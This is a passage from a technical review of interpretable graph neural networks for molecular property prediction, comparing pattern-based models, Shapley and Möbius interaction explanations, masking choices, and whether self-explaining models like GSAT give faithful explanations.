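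LIME usually alters features independently of each other, which is a problem when patterns overlap. It might test the network on a molecule that has a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens but no nitrogen bonded to an oxygen. No such molecule exists, so the network's output for it does little to explain how the network classifies real ones. The explanations can also be very long. LIME selected between 5 and 1,000 features in the experiments, and few people could use a list of 1,000 patterns.

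Jeon and Park then convert the selected patterns to an explanation subgraph. Their algorithm removes nodes from the graph as long as every selected pattern that was present stays present. Absent patterns don't restrict what it removes, so if the network labels a molecule "not mutagenic" mainly because it has no nitro group, the subgraph cannot show this. If all the selected patterns were absent, the rule would allow the algorithm to delete the whole molecule. LIME's feature list is more informative in such cases because it can include a pattern whose value is 0.

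Jeon and Park compare these subgraphs with the explanations that SubgraphX produces for GIN. GDLNN with LIME had a better balance of Fidelity− and sparsity on every dataset except BBBP, where neither was clearly ahead. But the comparison changes both the classifier and the explanation method, so it cannot show which made the difference. The classifier alone may account for much of it, because the selected patterns keep exactly the same values when GDLNN receives only the subgraph, while cutting the graph in GIN changes the vectors of all nodes near the cut. Applying the same explanation method to both classifiers would help separate the effect of the classifier from that of the method.

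GDLNN represents connections only inside a pattern. If one pattern describes a carbon ring and another a nitro group, a 1 for both does not show whether the nitro group is attached to the ring. The network can use that information only if mining has also produced a pattern that contains both parts and the bond between them. SLIM's table has an entry for every pair of landmarks, whereas GDLNN includes a connection only if it appears in a pattern with a high score.

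### Replacing LIME with a sum

Jeon, Park and Jang (2026), in *ProgNet*, remove the need for LIME by making the score a sum over the patterns that occur in the graph. For class $c$, the score is

$$f_c(G) = \sum_{P} \sigma(P, G)\,\big(v_c^{\top} h_P\big)\,\big(h_G^{\top} W h_P\big)$$

Here $h_P$ is a learned vector for pattern $P$, $v_c$ is a learned vector for the class, and $W$ is a learned matrix. Each term is the signed contribution of one pattern, and the contributions add up exactly to the score. On MUTAG, the model used 23 patterns. One of them dominated the decision for 10 of the 11 test molecules that the model labeled mutagenic. Removing that pattern from the model lowered the accuracy from 100% to 55%, which is good evidence that the model relied on it.

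But $h_G$ is the pooled vector of an ordinary graph neural network, so we still can't explain the size and sign of each contribution. In one molecule, the dominant pattern had negative values for both the mutagenic class and the molecule, which multiplied to a large positive contribution. In another molecule, the same pattern could count against the label. The ProgNet paper calls this flexibility a strength, but the user learns only that a pattern counted in favour of a label, not why it did so in that molecule.

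The exact sum does not guarantee perfect fidelity either, because cutting a graph down to the explanation changes the pooled vector, which changes the weight of every remaining pattern. ProgNet's Fidelity− was 0.18 on Mutagenicity and 0.40 on PROTEINS, compared with 0.35 and 0.67 for SubgraphX applied to a graph neural network.

The paper also reports a weakness in choosing patterns by precision alone. On MUTAG, every pattern chosen this way matched exactly the same test molecules. On Mutagenicity, the chosen patterns together matched only 38% of the test molecules, while a set of the same size that ProgNet selected to cover new graphs matched 99%. GDLNN also ranks patterns individually, although its $\epsilon$ gives some preference to common ones. If many of its patterns are near-duplicates, LIME may divide importance among them more or less arbitrarily.

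### Adding up curves instead of patterns

*The Interpretable and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks* (2024) gives up patterns altogether. Its model, GNAN, learns one function $f_k$ for each node feature and one function $\rho$ of the distance between nodes. Let $\ell_{ij}$ be the number of edges on the shortest path between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $n_i(\ell)$ the number of nodes at distance $\ell$ from node $i$. According to *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*, entry $k$ of node $i$'s vector is

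$$[h_i]_k = \sum_{j} \frac{1}{n_i(\ell_{ij})}\,\rho\Big(\frac{1}{1+\ell_{ij}}\Big)\, f_k(x_{jk})$$

and the score of the graph is the sum of all entries of all nodes. Changing the order of the sums makes the structure of the model clearer:

$$\text{score} = \sum_j c_j\, F(x_j), \qquad c_j = \sum_i \frac{\rho\big(1/(1+\ell_{ij})\big)}{n_i(\ell_{ij})}, \qquad F(x_j) = \sum_k f_k(x_{jk})$$

Each node contributes a value that depends on its own features, multiplied by a weight that depends on its position. Since every learned function takes a single number, a person can plot all of them and see the entire model. The plots are most useful for continuous features such as charge, because a feature that only records whether an atom is an oxygen gives just two points.

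The model pays for this by ignoring which atoms are next to each other. Suppose $\rho$ is 1 at distance 0, 0.5 at distance 1 and 0.2 at distance 2. In both nitromethane and acetic acid, the central atom has a weight of 2.5 and each outer atom has a weight of 1.37. The scores are

$$2.5\,F(\mathrm{N}) + 1.37\,[F(\mathrm{C}) + 2F(\mathrm{O})] \quad\text{and}\quad 2.5\,F(\mathrm{C}) + 1.37\,[F(\mathrm{C}) + 2F(\mathrm{O})]$$

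In GNAN, the oxygens contribute the same amount whether they are bonded to a nitrogen or a carbon, because the model represents connections only through distances and has no term for a pair of parts. It can learn that central nitrogens matter, but not that oxygens matter only when they are attached to a nitrogen.

Even in this model, assigning credit to nodes requires care. *Graph Additive Models* defines a node's score in GNAN as the sum of what it receives from all the others. If only oxygen has a nonzero value, with $F(\mathrm{O}) = 1$, the carbon in nitromethane scores 0.2 only because it is two bonds away from the oxygens. Grouping the sum instead by the node that supplies the value, as in the rearranged formula, gives the carbon zero and each oxygen 1.37.

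The GNAN paper reports accuracy competitive with popular graph neural networks. *Graph Mixing Additive Networks* (2025) warns that GNAN may do worse when features interact, and proposes functions that take several features of a node at once. These functions improve accuracy but make the features harder to read separately, because a function of five features has no simple plot. They still do not combine the features of neighbouring atoms. Another extension from 2025, G-NAMRFF, replaces the distance function with a polynomial filter computed from the graph's edges.

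### Fragments that explain a class

The "dependencies" in the title of *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* are between a graph and a fragment, and between a fragment and a class. Its model, GraphOracle, has no term for how two fragments are connected. With $z_G$ and $z_S$ for the pooled vectors of a graph and a fragment, the graph's dependency on the fragment is

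$$\psi(G, S) = \exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert z_G - z_S \rVert^2}{2\theta^2}\Big)$$

The experiments used sum pooling and $\theta = 1$. With these settings, a molecule without a pattern can have a higher dependency on it than a molecule that contains it. Suppose the vectors count carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms, so that a nitro fragment is (0, 1, 2). Glycine, an amino acid without a nitro group, is (2, 1, 2), which gives a dependency of 0.14. 4-nitroaniline, which contains a nitro group, is (6, 2, 2), and its dependency is nearly zero because the rest of the molecule moves its vector far from the fragment's. Training can produce better vectors than these counts.

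GraphOracle instead summarizes a whole class. A training penalty pushes the model to assign each fragment clearly to one class, so a short list of fragments might characterize mutagenic molecules in general. GraphOracle was less accurate than GIN on Mutagenicity, but both reached 83.4% on BACE, a set of molecules labeled by whether they inhibit a particular enzyme.

### How much accuracy does readability cost?

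The table shows the accuracy of the pattern-based models and three models that pool node vectors. All figures come from Jeon and Park except those for ProgNet, which come from its own paper.

| Model | NCI1 | Mutagenicity | PROTEINS | BBBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 81.3 | 81.0 | 71.3 | 82.9 |
| Graph attention network | 65.8 | 76.0 | 72.8 | 84.4 |
| Pooling without message passing | 77.8 | 80.1 | 71.7 | 83.4 |
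| PL4XGL | 72.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 86.3 |
| GDLNN | 83.3 | 81.1 | 68.1 | 88.2 |
| ProgNet | 81.5 | 79.7 | 71.1 | 86.7 |

The test sets contain only a tenth of each dataset, so small differences mean little. GDLNN's two-point lead over GIN on NCI1 amounts to about eight molecules. GIN reached 86.5% on BBBP in the ProgNet paper, which would remove most of GDLNN's advantage on that dataset.

The gap between PL4XGL and GDLNN on NCI1 is much larger, at 10.6 points or about 44 molecules. Both use patterns from the same mining method, so explaining each decision by a single pattern seems to reduce accuracy substantially on this dataset. Jeon and Park attribute the improvement to the neural network capturing more complex patterns, but it could also come simply from using many patterns at once. The comparison does not include a linear classifier on the same yes/no features, which would distinguish the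 two explanations. Such a classifier would also make LIME unnecessary, because each pattern would have a fixed weight.

Mining is also slow. It took 273 minutes on Mutagenicity, while training an ordinary graph neural network took 12 seconds. But SubgraphX took about ten hours to explain that network's predictions on the test set, so the patterns save time for anyone who needs many explanations. PL4XGL did not finish training within two days on HIV, a set of about 41,000 molecules.

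On PROTEINS, GDLNN's accuracy is 4.7 points below that of the best pooled model and 3.6 points below that of pooling without message passing. Simple averages of node features seem to carry information that the yes/no patterns miss. Jeon and Park suggest combining the two kinds of features. ProgNet combines them by using a pooled vector to set each pattern's weight, and reaches 71.1%. This recovers most of the lost accuracy, but uses the kind of vector that the patterns were meant to replace.

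## How can the effect of a connection be separated from the effects of its parts?

A table of connections or a list of matched patterns describes a graph but doesn't show whether the classifier's output depends on two parts jointly. Finding that out requires comparing the model's outputs with and without each part, which is possible for any classifier, including one that pools all its node vectors into a single vector.

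### What a Shapley value conceals

Suppose a model outputs 0 for a molecule when both its ring and its nitro group are masked, 1 when either one is present alone, and 5 when both are present. The interaction effect is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3.

A Shapley value is a part's average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the parts. The ring adds 1 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 2.5, and so is the nitro group's. A model with outputs of 0, 2.5, 2.5 and 5 would give the same two values with no interaction effect at all. For a set $N$ of $n$ parts, the general formula is

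$$\phi(i) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\nu(T \cup \{i\}) - \nu(T)\big]$$

where $\nu(T)$ is the output when only the parts in $T$ are present.

Möbius interactions keep the joint effects separate. The Möbius interaction of a set $S$ is the amount that appears only when all of $S$ is present:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\nu(T)$$

In the example, the ring alone adds 1, the nitro group alone adds 1, and having both adds another 3, for a total of 5. The Shapley value divides each amount equally among the parts that produce it, so the ring and the nitro group each get 1 + 3/2 = 2.5.

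A graph with many parts has too many Möbius interactions to read, so researchers summarize them with Shapley interactions. The user chooses the largest group size that gets its own scores, and the method distributes the effects of larger groups among the smaller ones. The score for a pair is usually an average of its interaction effect over all sets of other parts that could be present.

### Cutting the bond

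The interaction effect could be 3 even if the bond between the ring and the nitro group does not matter, because the model may only require both parts to be present, as with the grid and the house in Grid-House. The output when both parts are present but the bond is missing helps to settle whether the bond matters. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that the bond has no effect when either part is masked.

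| Output without the bond | Joint effect of the parts without the bond | Added by the bond |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |

*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) describes how to set up such comparisons. The players in the Shapley formula can be edges instead of nodes, so that leaving out a player removes an edge but keeps its two nodes. Rings and functional groups can also be players. The paper's experiments use single nodes.

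### A large coefficient in SLIM's matrix

SLIM's interaction matrix $C = W^{\top} A W$ has an entry for each pair of landmarks. Zhang and colleagues suggested using the classifier's coefficients to identify important connections. Even with a linear classifier, however, a large coefficient may reflect the effect of one part alone.

The reason is that each node spreads a total weight of 1 over the landmarks. Adding up row $k$ of the matrix therefore gives

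$$\sum_l C_{kl} = \sum_u W_{uk} \sum_v A_{uv} \sum_l W_{vl} = \sum_u W_{uk}\, d_u$$

where $d_u$ is the number of neighbours of node $u$. The row sum counts the parts of type $k$, each multiplied by its number of neighbours. What those neighbours are makes no difference.

In both of the earlier paths, A-A-B-B and A-B-A-B, one A node has one neighbour and the other has two, so row A adds up to 3. A classifier with a coefficient of 1 on every entry in row A and 0 elsewhere gives both paths a score of 3. The paths have the same nodes but different connections, and this classifier cannot tell them apart. Yet a reader who saw the coefficient of 1 for A–B in the table would conclude that connections between A and B raise the score.

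Since the matrix is symmetric, the same holds for any coefficients of the form $\theta_{kl} = a_k + a_l$. The score is then

$$\sum_{k,l} (a_k + a_l)\, C_{kl} = 2 \sum_k a_k \sum_u W_{uk}\, d_u$$

which is a sum of separate effects of each type of part. Only departures from this pattern depend on which parts are connected to which. For two landmarks with symmetric coefficients, the departure is $\theta_{AB} - (\theta_{AA} + \theta_{BB})/2$. It is zero for the classifier above, once we split its A–B coefficient evenly between the two equal entries. For a classifier with −1 for connections within a type and +1 for connections between A and B, it is 2, so that classifier does use the pairing.

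The normalised matrix from the SLIM experiments divides each entry by the amounts $p_k$ and $p_l$ of its two parts, which makes the problem harder to see but does not remove it. The sum of the entries in row $k$, each weighted by $p_l$, is the average number of neighbours of a part of type $k$. If the amounts are similar across graphs, fixed coefficients can approximate this sum, and those coefficients will again look like evidence about connections.

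### Giving single parts priority

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) studies the same ambiguity in models that add up effects of single variables and of pairs. Part of an effect can be moved from a pair to its single variables, or back, without changing any prediction, so the same model can support contradictory interpretations. The paper reports such contradictions in models trained on real datasets.

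Their solution is a convention called the functional ANOVA decomposition. It credits single variables with everything they can explain and counts only the remainder as a pure interaction effect. For a table of pair effects, this means subtracting the average of each row and column and adding it to the single effects, until every row and column averages zero. Applied to SLIM's coefficients with equal weight on every entry, the procedure would turn the misleading row of ones into zeros.

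Lengerich and colleagues show that, under this convention, "both parts are present" and "at least one part is present" contain the same pure interaction with opposite signs, even though they look like different kinds of interaction. The rest of each consists of the effects of single parts.

In the example with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 5, suppose all four cases are equally common. The average output is 1.75. Each part adds 1.25 when present and subtracts 1.25 when absent. The pure interaction is +0.75 when both parts or neither are present, and −0.75 when only one is. For the full molecule, the sum is 1.75 + 1.25 + 1.25 + 0.75 = 5. The pure interaction contributes 0.75 of the 5, whereas the Möbius interaction contributed 3. Both methods describe the same model and differ only in how much of the score they credit to the interaction. Adding the pure interaction's values for both parts and neither,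 then subtracting its values for the two single-part cases, still gives 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 3.

The credit also depends on the data. If 45% of molecules have both parts, 45% have neither and 5% have each part alone, the pure interaction in the full molecule falls from 0.75 to 0.15, because the parts nearly always occur together and single effects can account for almost everything in the common cases. This is a practical concern because chemical groups do tend to occur together. Lengerich and colleagues hold that the correct weights are those of the true data distribution, but one has to estimate that distribution from limited data. The preference for single effects is also a choice. It makes decompositions comparable, but it can make a joint effect look small in a model that depends on it heavily for a few unusual molecules.

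### Exact interactions from a pooled model

None of these definitions requires a model with explicit parts. GraphSHAP-IQ (Muschalik et al., 2025) computes exact Möbius and Shapley interactions between the nodes of a graph for ordinary pooled models. It masks a node by replacing the node's features with the average over all nodes in the graph, and it leaves the edges in place.

Trying every set of nodes is feasible only for small graphs. Ten atoms have 1,024 subsets, and 30 atoms have about a billion. GraphSHAP-IQ avoids most of these subsets because message passing has a limited range. After $\ell$ rounds, the vector of node $i$ depends only on its neighbourhood $N_i$, the nodes within $\ell$ edges. If a set $S$ contains a node $j$ outside this neighbourhood, each subset without $j$ in the formula for $m(S)$ pairs up with the same subset plus $j$. Node $i$ has the same vector in both cases,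 and the two terms have opposite signs, so they cancel.

Linear pooling and a linear output layer only add and rescale the node vectors, so the Möbius interactions of the whole model are sums of those of the nodes. A set of atoms can therefore have a nonzero interaction only if it fits inside the neighbourhood of some node. The method runs the model once for each such set, which takes at most

$$\sum_{i} 2^{|N_i|}$$

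runs. The cost grows linearly with the number of nodes as long as the neighbourhoods stay the same size, but exponentially with the size of the neighbourhoods. In 4-nitroaniline, the saving disappears quickly:

| Rounds of message passing | Largest neighbourhood | Sets to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 atoms | 53 |
| 2 | 8 atoms | 367 |
| 3 | 10 atoms | 1,024 |

After three rounds, one of the ring carbons is within range of all ten atoms, so no set can be left out. The method saves more model runs on larger molecules. One mutagenic molecule with 30 atoms took 7,693 runs instead of a billion. Across the mutagenicity dataset, the method reduced the number of runs by a factor of roughly 100,000 for models with one round, 10,000 with two and 100 with three.

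The explanations included joint effects that scores for single atoms would have hidden. In the 30-atom molecule, interactions within the NO₂ groups contributed the most, rather than the nitrogen atoms on their own. For a model trained to detect benzene rings, Muschalik and colleagues found that the largest positive Möbius interaction in a 21-atom molecule was among the six carbons of the ring. The model correctly classified pyridine, a similar ring in which a nitrogen replaces one carbon, as not benzene. The nitrogen's Möbius interaction on its own was zero, but it had nonzero pair interactions with the neighbouring carbons.

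These examples cover only a handful of molecules, and their agreement with chemistry is evidence that the explanations are plausible. The mutagenicity result is also less surprising because, according to the paper's appendix, the dataset kept only the 1,768 of 4,337 molecules whose labels match the presence or absence of known toxic groups, including NO₂. The benzene result is more informative about the method. A model that has learned to require the whole ring should show a six-way effect, which no list of atom scores could have revealed.

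### When the readout is not linear

The argument fails if a nonlinear classifier follows the pooling step, because the classifier's cross terms can involve nodes too far apart to exchange messages. Any of the $2^n$ sets of nodes may then have an interaction. Max pooling and attention pooling cause the same problem. Muschalik and colleagues point out that several methods based on Shapley values, including SubgraphX, implicitly treat interactions beyond the range of message passing as negligible.

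The version of SLIM that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2020 also fails the condition, because it has a hidden layer after the matrix and because dividing by the amounts $p_k$ and $p_l$ makes each entry depend on every node in the graph. Exact joint effects are therefore easier to compute for a plain pooled model with a linear readout than for SLIM, even though SLIM was designed to represent interactions.

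GraphSHAP-IQ requires a lot of computation on dense graphs, even with a linear readout. Heidari and Rabusseau ran it on a molecule of 47 atoms whose largest neighbourhood had 17, which needed 286,782 model runs and took over 15 minutes. On the PROTEINS dataset, the method was feasible for fewer than 30% of the graphs.

Their own method, TN-SHAP-G, works with any readout. It runs the model on a sample of masked graphs and fits a simpler function, a tensor network, to the outputs. In this network, each node of the graph has a small table of numbers, and the graph's edges link neighbouring tables. This structure allows Shapley values and interactions to be calculated without running the original model again. On Mutagenicity graphs with at most 20 nodes, the results had an average cosine similarity of 0.993 with the exact Shapley values and 0.969 with the exact pair interactions, where 1 means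 that two lists of scores are proportional.

TN-SHAP-G is slow for a single explanation because it has to fit the function first. In one comparison on 20 molecules, it took 198 seconds per explanation, compared with 12 for GraphSHAP-IQ, and was faster for most molecules only after about 50 queries on the same graph. A low-budget version on a GPU cut the fitting time to about four seconds.

The design also favours local effects, because any joint effect of distant nodes must pass through all the links between them. On a graph transformer, a model in which every node can attend to every other, the fitted function explained only 52% of the variation in the outputs, against over 90% for ordinary message-passing models. For larger graphs, Heidari and Rabusseau compute interactions only for pairs of nodes that share an edge. This keeps the number of pairs manageable but would miss a joint effect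 between distant parts, such as the grid and the house.

### Do edges work together?

Another post hoc method, SeeExplainer, looks for joint effects among edges. In *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that scoring edges one at a time misses groups such as the nitro group, whose edges matter more together than separately. SeeExplainer first divides the graph into pieces called granular balls. In a graph of $n$ nodes, the roughly $\sqrt{n}$ nodes with the most neighbours become centres, and every other node joins a centre by a search outwards along the edges. The method then keeps splitting a ball in two as long as the halves' edge-to-node ratios add up to more than the whole ball's ratio.

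Next, SeeExplainer removes each ball and each edge between balls once, and records how much the output falls. The explanation consists of every ball or edge whose removal lowers the output by more than the average for a single edge.

Chen and colleagues tested SeeExplainer on ten datasets with two types of graph neural network. They scored explanations by Fidelity+ minus Fidelity−, where higher is better. SeeExplainer came first in all 20 comparisons. With GIN, it scored 64.2 on MUTAG and 78.6 on Mutagenicity, while the next best method scored 41.3 and 55.6.

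The method does not compute an interaction effect, because it does not subtract each edge's separate effect from the effect of the whole ball. Suppose a ball has four edges that each contribute 0.1, with no joint effect. Removing the ball lowers the output by 0.4, well above the average for one edge, so the method includes the ball in the explanation. Chen and colleagues would interpret this as positive synergy. The division into balls does not reveal synergy either, since it depends only on the shape of the graph and would be the same for any model.

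Chen and colleagues' more direct evidence comes from removing parts of the explanations. With GIN on MUTAG, explanations scored 16.1 without the edges between balls and 11.5 without the balls. These scores add up to 27.6, far below the full explanation's 64.2, and they conclude that SeeExplainer captures synergy. The same pattern held in 11 of the 20 comparisons.

A model with no interaction effects would also produce this pattern. Suppose a model outputs 0 for an empty graph and 1.0 for a particular graph, with 0.5 coming from the balls in the explanation, 0.4 from the edges between them and 0.1 from the rest.

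| Explanation | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and edges | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Balls only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Edges only | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The full explanation scores 0.8, while the scores of its two halves add up to −0.2, even though every contribution is purely additive. The gap of 1.0 is the output for the whole graph, which the full score subtracts once and the sum of the two halves subtracts twice.

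The comparison between SeeExplainer and other methods does not match explanations by size. Chen and colleagues averaged each method's scores over five levels of sparsity, from 0.5 to 0.9, but SeeExplainer's explanation stays the same at every level. If that explanation contains more of the graph than the others do, its size alone could raise its score. SeeExplainer's high scores may still mean that it finds useful explanations.

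### What stands in for a missing atom

All these calculations require outputs for graphs with something missing. A graph neural network cannot ignore an atom, so researchers have to replace the atom's features or delete it, and the choice can create or remove an interaction effect.

The interaction effect can depend on whether a missing part is deleted or replaced. Suppose a SLIM classifier has a coefficient of 1 on every entry in row A, and a graph has one A node joined to one B node. The graph's score is 1. Deleting B leaves A with no neighbours, so the score is 0. Deleting A, or both nodes, also gives 0. The interaction effect is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If we instead replace a missing part with a blank third type and keep the edge, A still has a neighbour when B is missing, so the score stays at 1. The interaction effect is then 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. Deletion measures whether one part's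 effect on the score depends on the presence of the other part and the edge between them, while replacement measures whether the effect of one part's type depends on the other's type.

GraphSHAP-IQ masks an atom by replacing its features with the average over all atoms in the molecule, so the effect of masking depends on the molecule's composition. Leaving out hydrogens, 60% of the atoms in 4-nitroaniline are carbon, 20% are nitrogen and 20% are oxygen, so masking an oxygen changes its features much more than masking a carbon does. In benzene without its hydrogens, every atom is carbon, so masking changes nothing and all Shapley values and interactions are zero, even for a model that recognises benzene perfectly.

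Heidari and Rabusseau compared three stand-ins on small Mutagenicity graphs: the average features, all zeros and all ones. The standard deviation of the model's output across masked versions of a graph was 0.20 with the average, 0.24 with zeros and 6.45 with ones, which give the model atoms that belong to every element at once. They measured how well TN-SHAP-G recovers the exact Shapley values under each stand-in, and they describe Shapley values as robust to the choice. However, the exact values could still differ from one stand-in to another.

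They also tried deleting nodes, and the recovery of pair interactions fell from 0.991 to 0.886. They attribute the drop to the way deletion changes message passing. Muschalik and colleagues avoid deletion because models trained on whole molecules perform poorly on isolated fragments. A fragment may get an odd output only because the training data contained nothing like it.

A third approach, the Myerson value, runs the model separately on each connected piece of the remaining graph and adds up the outputs. This rules out joint effects between pieces that are not connected. If the grid and the house were present with nothing between them, it would assign them no interaction, even for a model that requires both. The joint effect would appear only when the nodes that link them are also present.

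The functional ANOVA has similar variants. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) distinguishes baseline, marginal and conditional versions, which differ in what they substitute for missing features. No version is correct for every purpose, so an interaction effect means little unless the substitute is reported with it.

### How many interactions would a reader face?

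Exact interactions are of limited use when there are too many to read. For the 30-atom molecule, each of the 7,693 model runs corresponds to a set of atoms that may have a nonzero interaction. Restricting the explanation to single atoms and pairs still leaves 30 numbers for the atoms and up to 435 for the pairs.

Pair scores also become harder to interpret when the real effect involves more than two atoms. Suppose a model outputs 1 if all six carbons of a ring are present and 0 otherwise. Its only nonzero Möbius interaction is a six-way effect of 1. Two standard ways of summarising it, both of which Muschalik and colleagues use, give quite different results:

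| Summary | Each atom | Each of the 15 pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius interactions | 0 | 0 | 1, all from the six-way effect |
| Shapley values | 1/6 | none | 1 |
| 2-SII | −1/3 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor, pairs | 0 | 1/15 | 1 |

Under 2-SII, every atom has a negative score, although adding an atom never lowers the output. The pair scores add up to more than the total, and the negative atom scores offset the excess. Someone who read only the atom scores would wrongly conclude that atoms lower the output.

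Parts help here with any classifier design, including a pooled model with any readout. With the nitro group, the ring and the amino group as players, 4-nitroaniline has three single effects, three pair effects and one three-way effect, which take only eight model runs to compute exactly. A chemist could read all seven numbers, and the six-way effect of the ring would be part of the ring's single effect.

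The analyst has to choose the parts, and that choice determines which effects an explanation can show. If the analyst treats a nitro group as one part, the explanation cannot show whether the model needs both oxygens or only one. If the analyst splits a ring that the model uses as a whole, the ring's single effect will look like an interaction between its halves. Chemists have standard lists of functional groups to start from, but proteins and social networks have no equally obvious set of parts.

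## Can a built-in explanation be unrelated to the decision?

Measuring interaction effects requires running a model many extra times with parts of the graph masked or deleted. Self-explainable models are meant to provide an explanation without these extra runs. In the most common design, a selector picks the subgraph that serves as the explanation, and a classifier predicts the label from it.

### How GSAT selects a subgraph

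A widely used example is GSAT (Graph Stochastic Attention), which Miao, Liu and Li (2022) introduced in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. Message passing first gives each node a vector. For each edge, a small network takes the vectors of the two end nodes and outputs a probability $p_{uv}$. During training, GSAT keeps each edge with this probability, and the classifier has to predict the label from the edges that remain. If dropping an edge would cause errors, training should push its probability towards 1. The edge selector and the classifier share one graph neural network and differ only in their last layers.

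The training loss adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss:

$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \beta \sum_{(u,v)} D(p_{uv}), \qquad D(p) = p\log(p/r) + (1-p)\log\big((1-p)/(1-r)\big)$$

The penalty is zero when every edge has probability $r$, which is 0.7 by default. Keeping one edge with certainty adds a penalty of $\beta \log(1/0.7)$, or about $0.36\beta$, so it is worthwhile only if the edge improves the predictions enough. After training, the user ranks the edges by probability and takes the top ones as the explanation.

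The design seems to guarantee faithfulness because a classifier cannot use what it does not receive. This argument is weaker for GSAT than for models that delete everything outside the selection, because GSAT's unselected edges still have a 70% chance of reaching the classifier.

Miao and colleagues also offer a theorem, which they describe as guaranteed interpretability. GSAT's loss approximates the goal of finding the subgraph $G_S$ that maximises

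$$I(G_S; Y) - \beta\, I(G_S; G)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $Y$ is the label and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. If every graph contains a pattern that determines the label, and the label in turn determines the pattern, then selecting that pattern is optimal.

In the GSAT paper's experiments, the method recovered known patterns well. Its AUROC was 0.987 on BA-2Motifs and 0.996 on a set of mutagenic molecules where NO₂ and NH₂ groups counted as correct, compared with 0.67 and 0.62 for GNNExplainer. Its accuracy stayed close to that of a plain Graph Isomorphism Network on most datasets. These AUROCs measure plausibility, or how well the highlighted patterns match the expected ones, so they don't show whether the model relied on those patterns.

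### A selector that signals the label

The argument for faithfulness relies on the classifier receiving only the selected subgraph, but the selector receives the whole graph. The selector can therefore predict the label and encode it in its choice of subgraph.

Azzolin and colleagues illustrate this with a synthetic dataset called RBGV. Random edges connect red and blue nodes, and a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, both without edges. The following model classifies every graph correctly:

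$$e(G) = \begin{cases} \text{green node} & \text{if red} \ge \text{blue} \\ \text{violet node} & \text{if blue} > \text{red} \end{cases} \qquad g(R) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } R \text{ is the green node} \\ 1 & \text{if } R \text{ is the violet node} \\ 0.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a graph with five blue nodes and three red ones, the selector $e$ compares the two counts and picks the violet node. The classifier $g$ receives only that node and outputs 1. If the counts were reversed, the selector would pick the green node and the classifier would output 0. Accuracy is perfect because the selector compares the counts correctly and its choice of node passes the result to the classifier.

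The explanation is nevertheless uninformative, because both nodes occur in every graph and so neither can distinguish positive graphs from negative ones. The red and blue nodes that determine the label never appear in the explanation. A user who repeatedly saw the violet node highlighted in positive graphs would probably conclude that violet nodes make a graph positive. Swapping green and violet in both networks would reverse all the explanations without changing any predictions. The violet node explains the classifier's output, since the classifier receives nothing else, but not the output of the whole model.

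The theorem generalises the example. Suppose the label depends on the graph without noise, and every graph contains a set of nodes with one node $z_y$ for each label $y$. Azzolin and colleagues call this an anchor set. With $\phi(G)$ for the true label, they prove that the model

$$e(G) = z_{\phi(G)}, \qquad g(z_y) = y$$

achieves the lowest possible expected loss for GSAT and four other designs. These include SMGNN, which penalises the size of the explanation, and CAL, which also trains a classifier on the rest of the graph.

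The proof for GSAT uses a version that scores nodes instead of edges, and it assumes that every score is either 1 (selected) or $r$ (not selected). All predictions are correct and fully confident, so the classification loss is zero. Each selected node adds $\beta\log(1/r)$ to the loss, and the others add nothing. An explanation must contain at least one node, so no model can have a loss below $\beta\log(1/r)$.

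This is consistent with the theorem of Miao and colleagues, which shows that the true pattern is an optimum but not that it is the only one. Suppose two labels are equally common, so the label carries one bit of information. The true pattern shares one bit with the label and one bit with the graph, so its objective value is $1-\beta$. The choice between a green and a violet node also shares one bit with each, so it has the same value.

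GSAT's actual loss can even favour the signal, because it penalises every selected node. Consider a set of molecules that all contain bonded carbons, where a nitro group determines whether a molecule is mutagenic. A selector could pick two bonded carbons to signal "mutagenic" and a single carbon to signal "not mutagenic". With $r = 0.7$, the penalty is $0.71\beta$ for the pair and $1.07\beta$ for the three atoms of the nitro group. Azzolin and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the signal subgraphs need not occur in every graph. If they are no larger than the true patterns, they do at least as well under the losses of all five designs.

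The selector must also be able to compute the label at the node it picks. In ordinary message passing, a node without edges receives no messages, so its score could not depend on the red and blue nodes. The networks in these experiments also add a summary of the whole graph to every node's vector in each round, so even the score of a node without edges can depend on them. In a small molecule, a few rounds of ordinary message passing can have nearly the same effect.

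### What ordinary training produced

Training may not find an optimal solution even if one exists, so Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT, SMGNN and DIR with their usual losses and chose settings that favour small explanations. DIR keeps a fixed share of each graph and falls outside the theorem. They used four datasets: RBGV, MUTAG, MNISTsp (handwritten digits converted to graphs of image patches) and SST2P (sentences converted to graphs and labelled by sentiment). The table lists the cases they describe.

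| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | What the explanations highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | DIR | 98.0 | Green and violet nodes |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9 | Green and violet nodes |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8 | Background pixels |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7 | The digit |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6 | Single atoms |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9 | Single atoms |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5 | Punctuation and very common words |
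| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0 | The whole graph |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0 | Emotional words |

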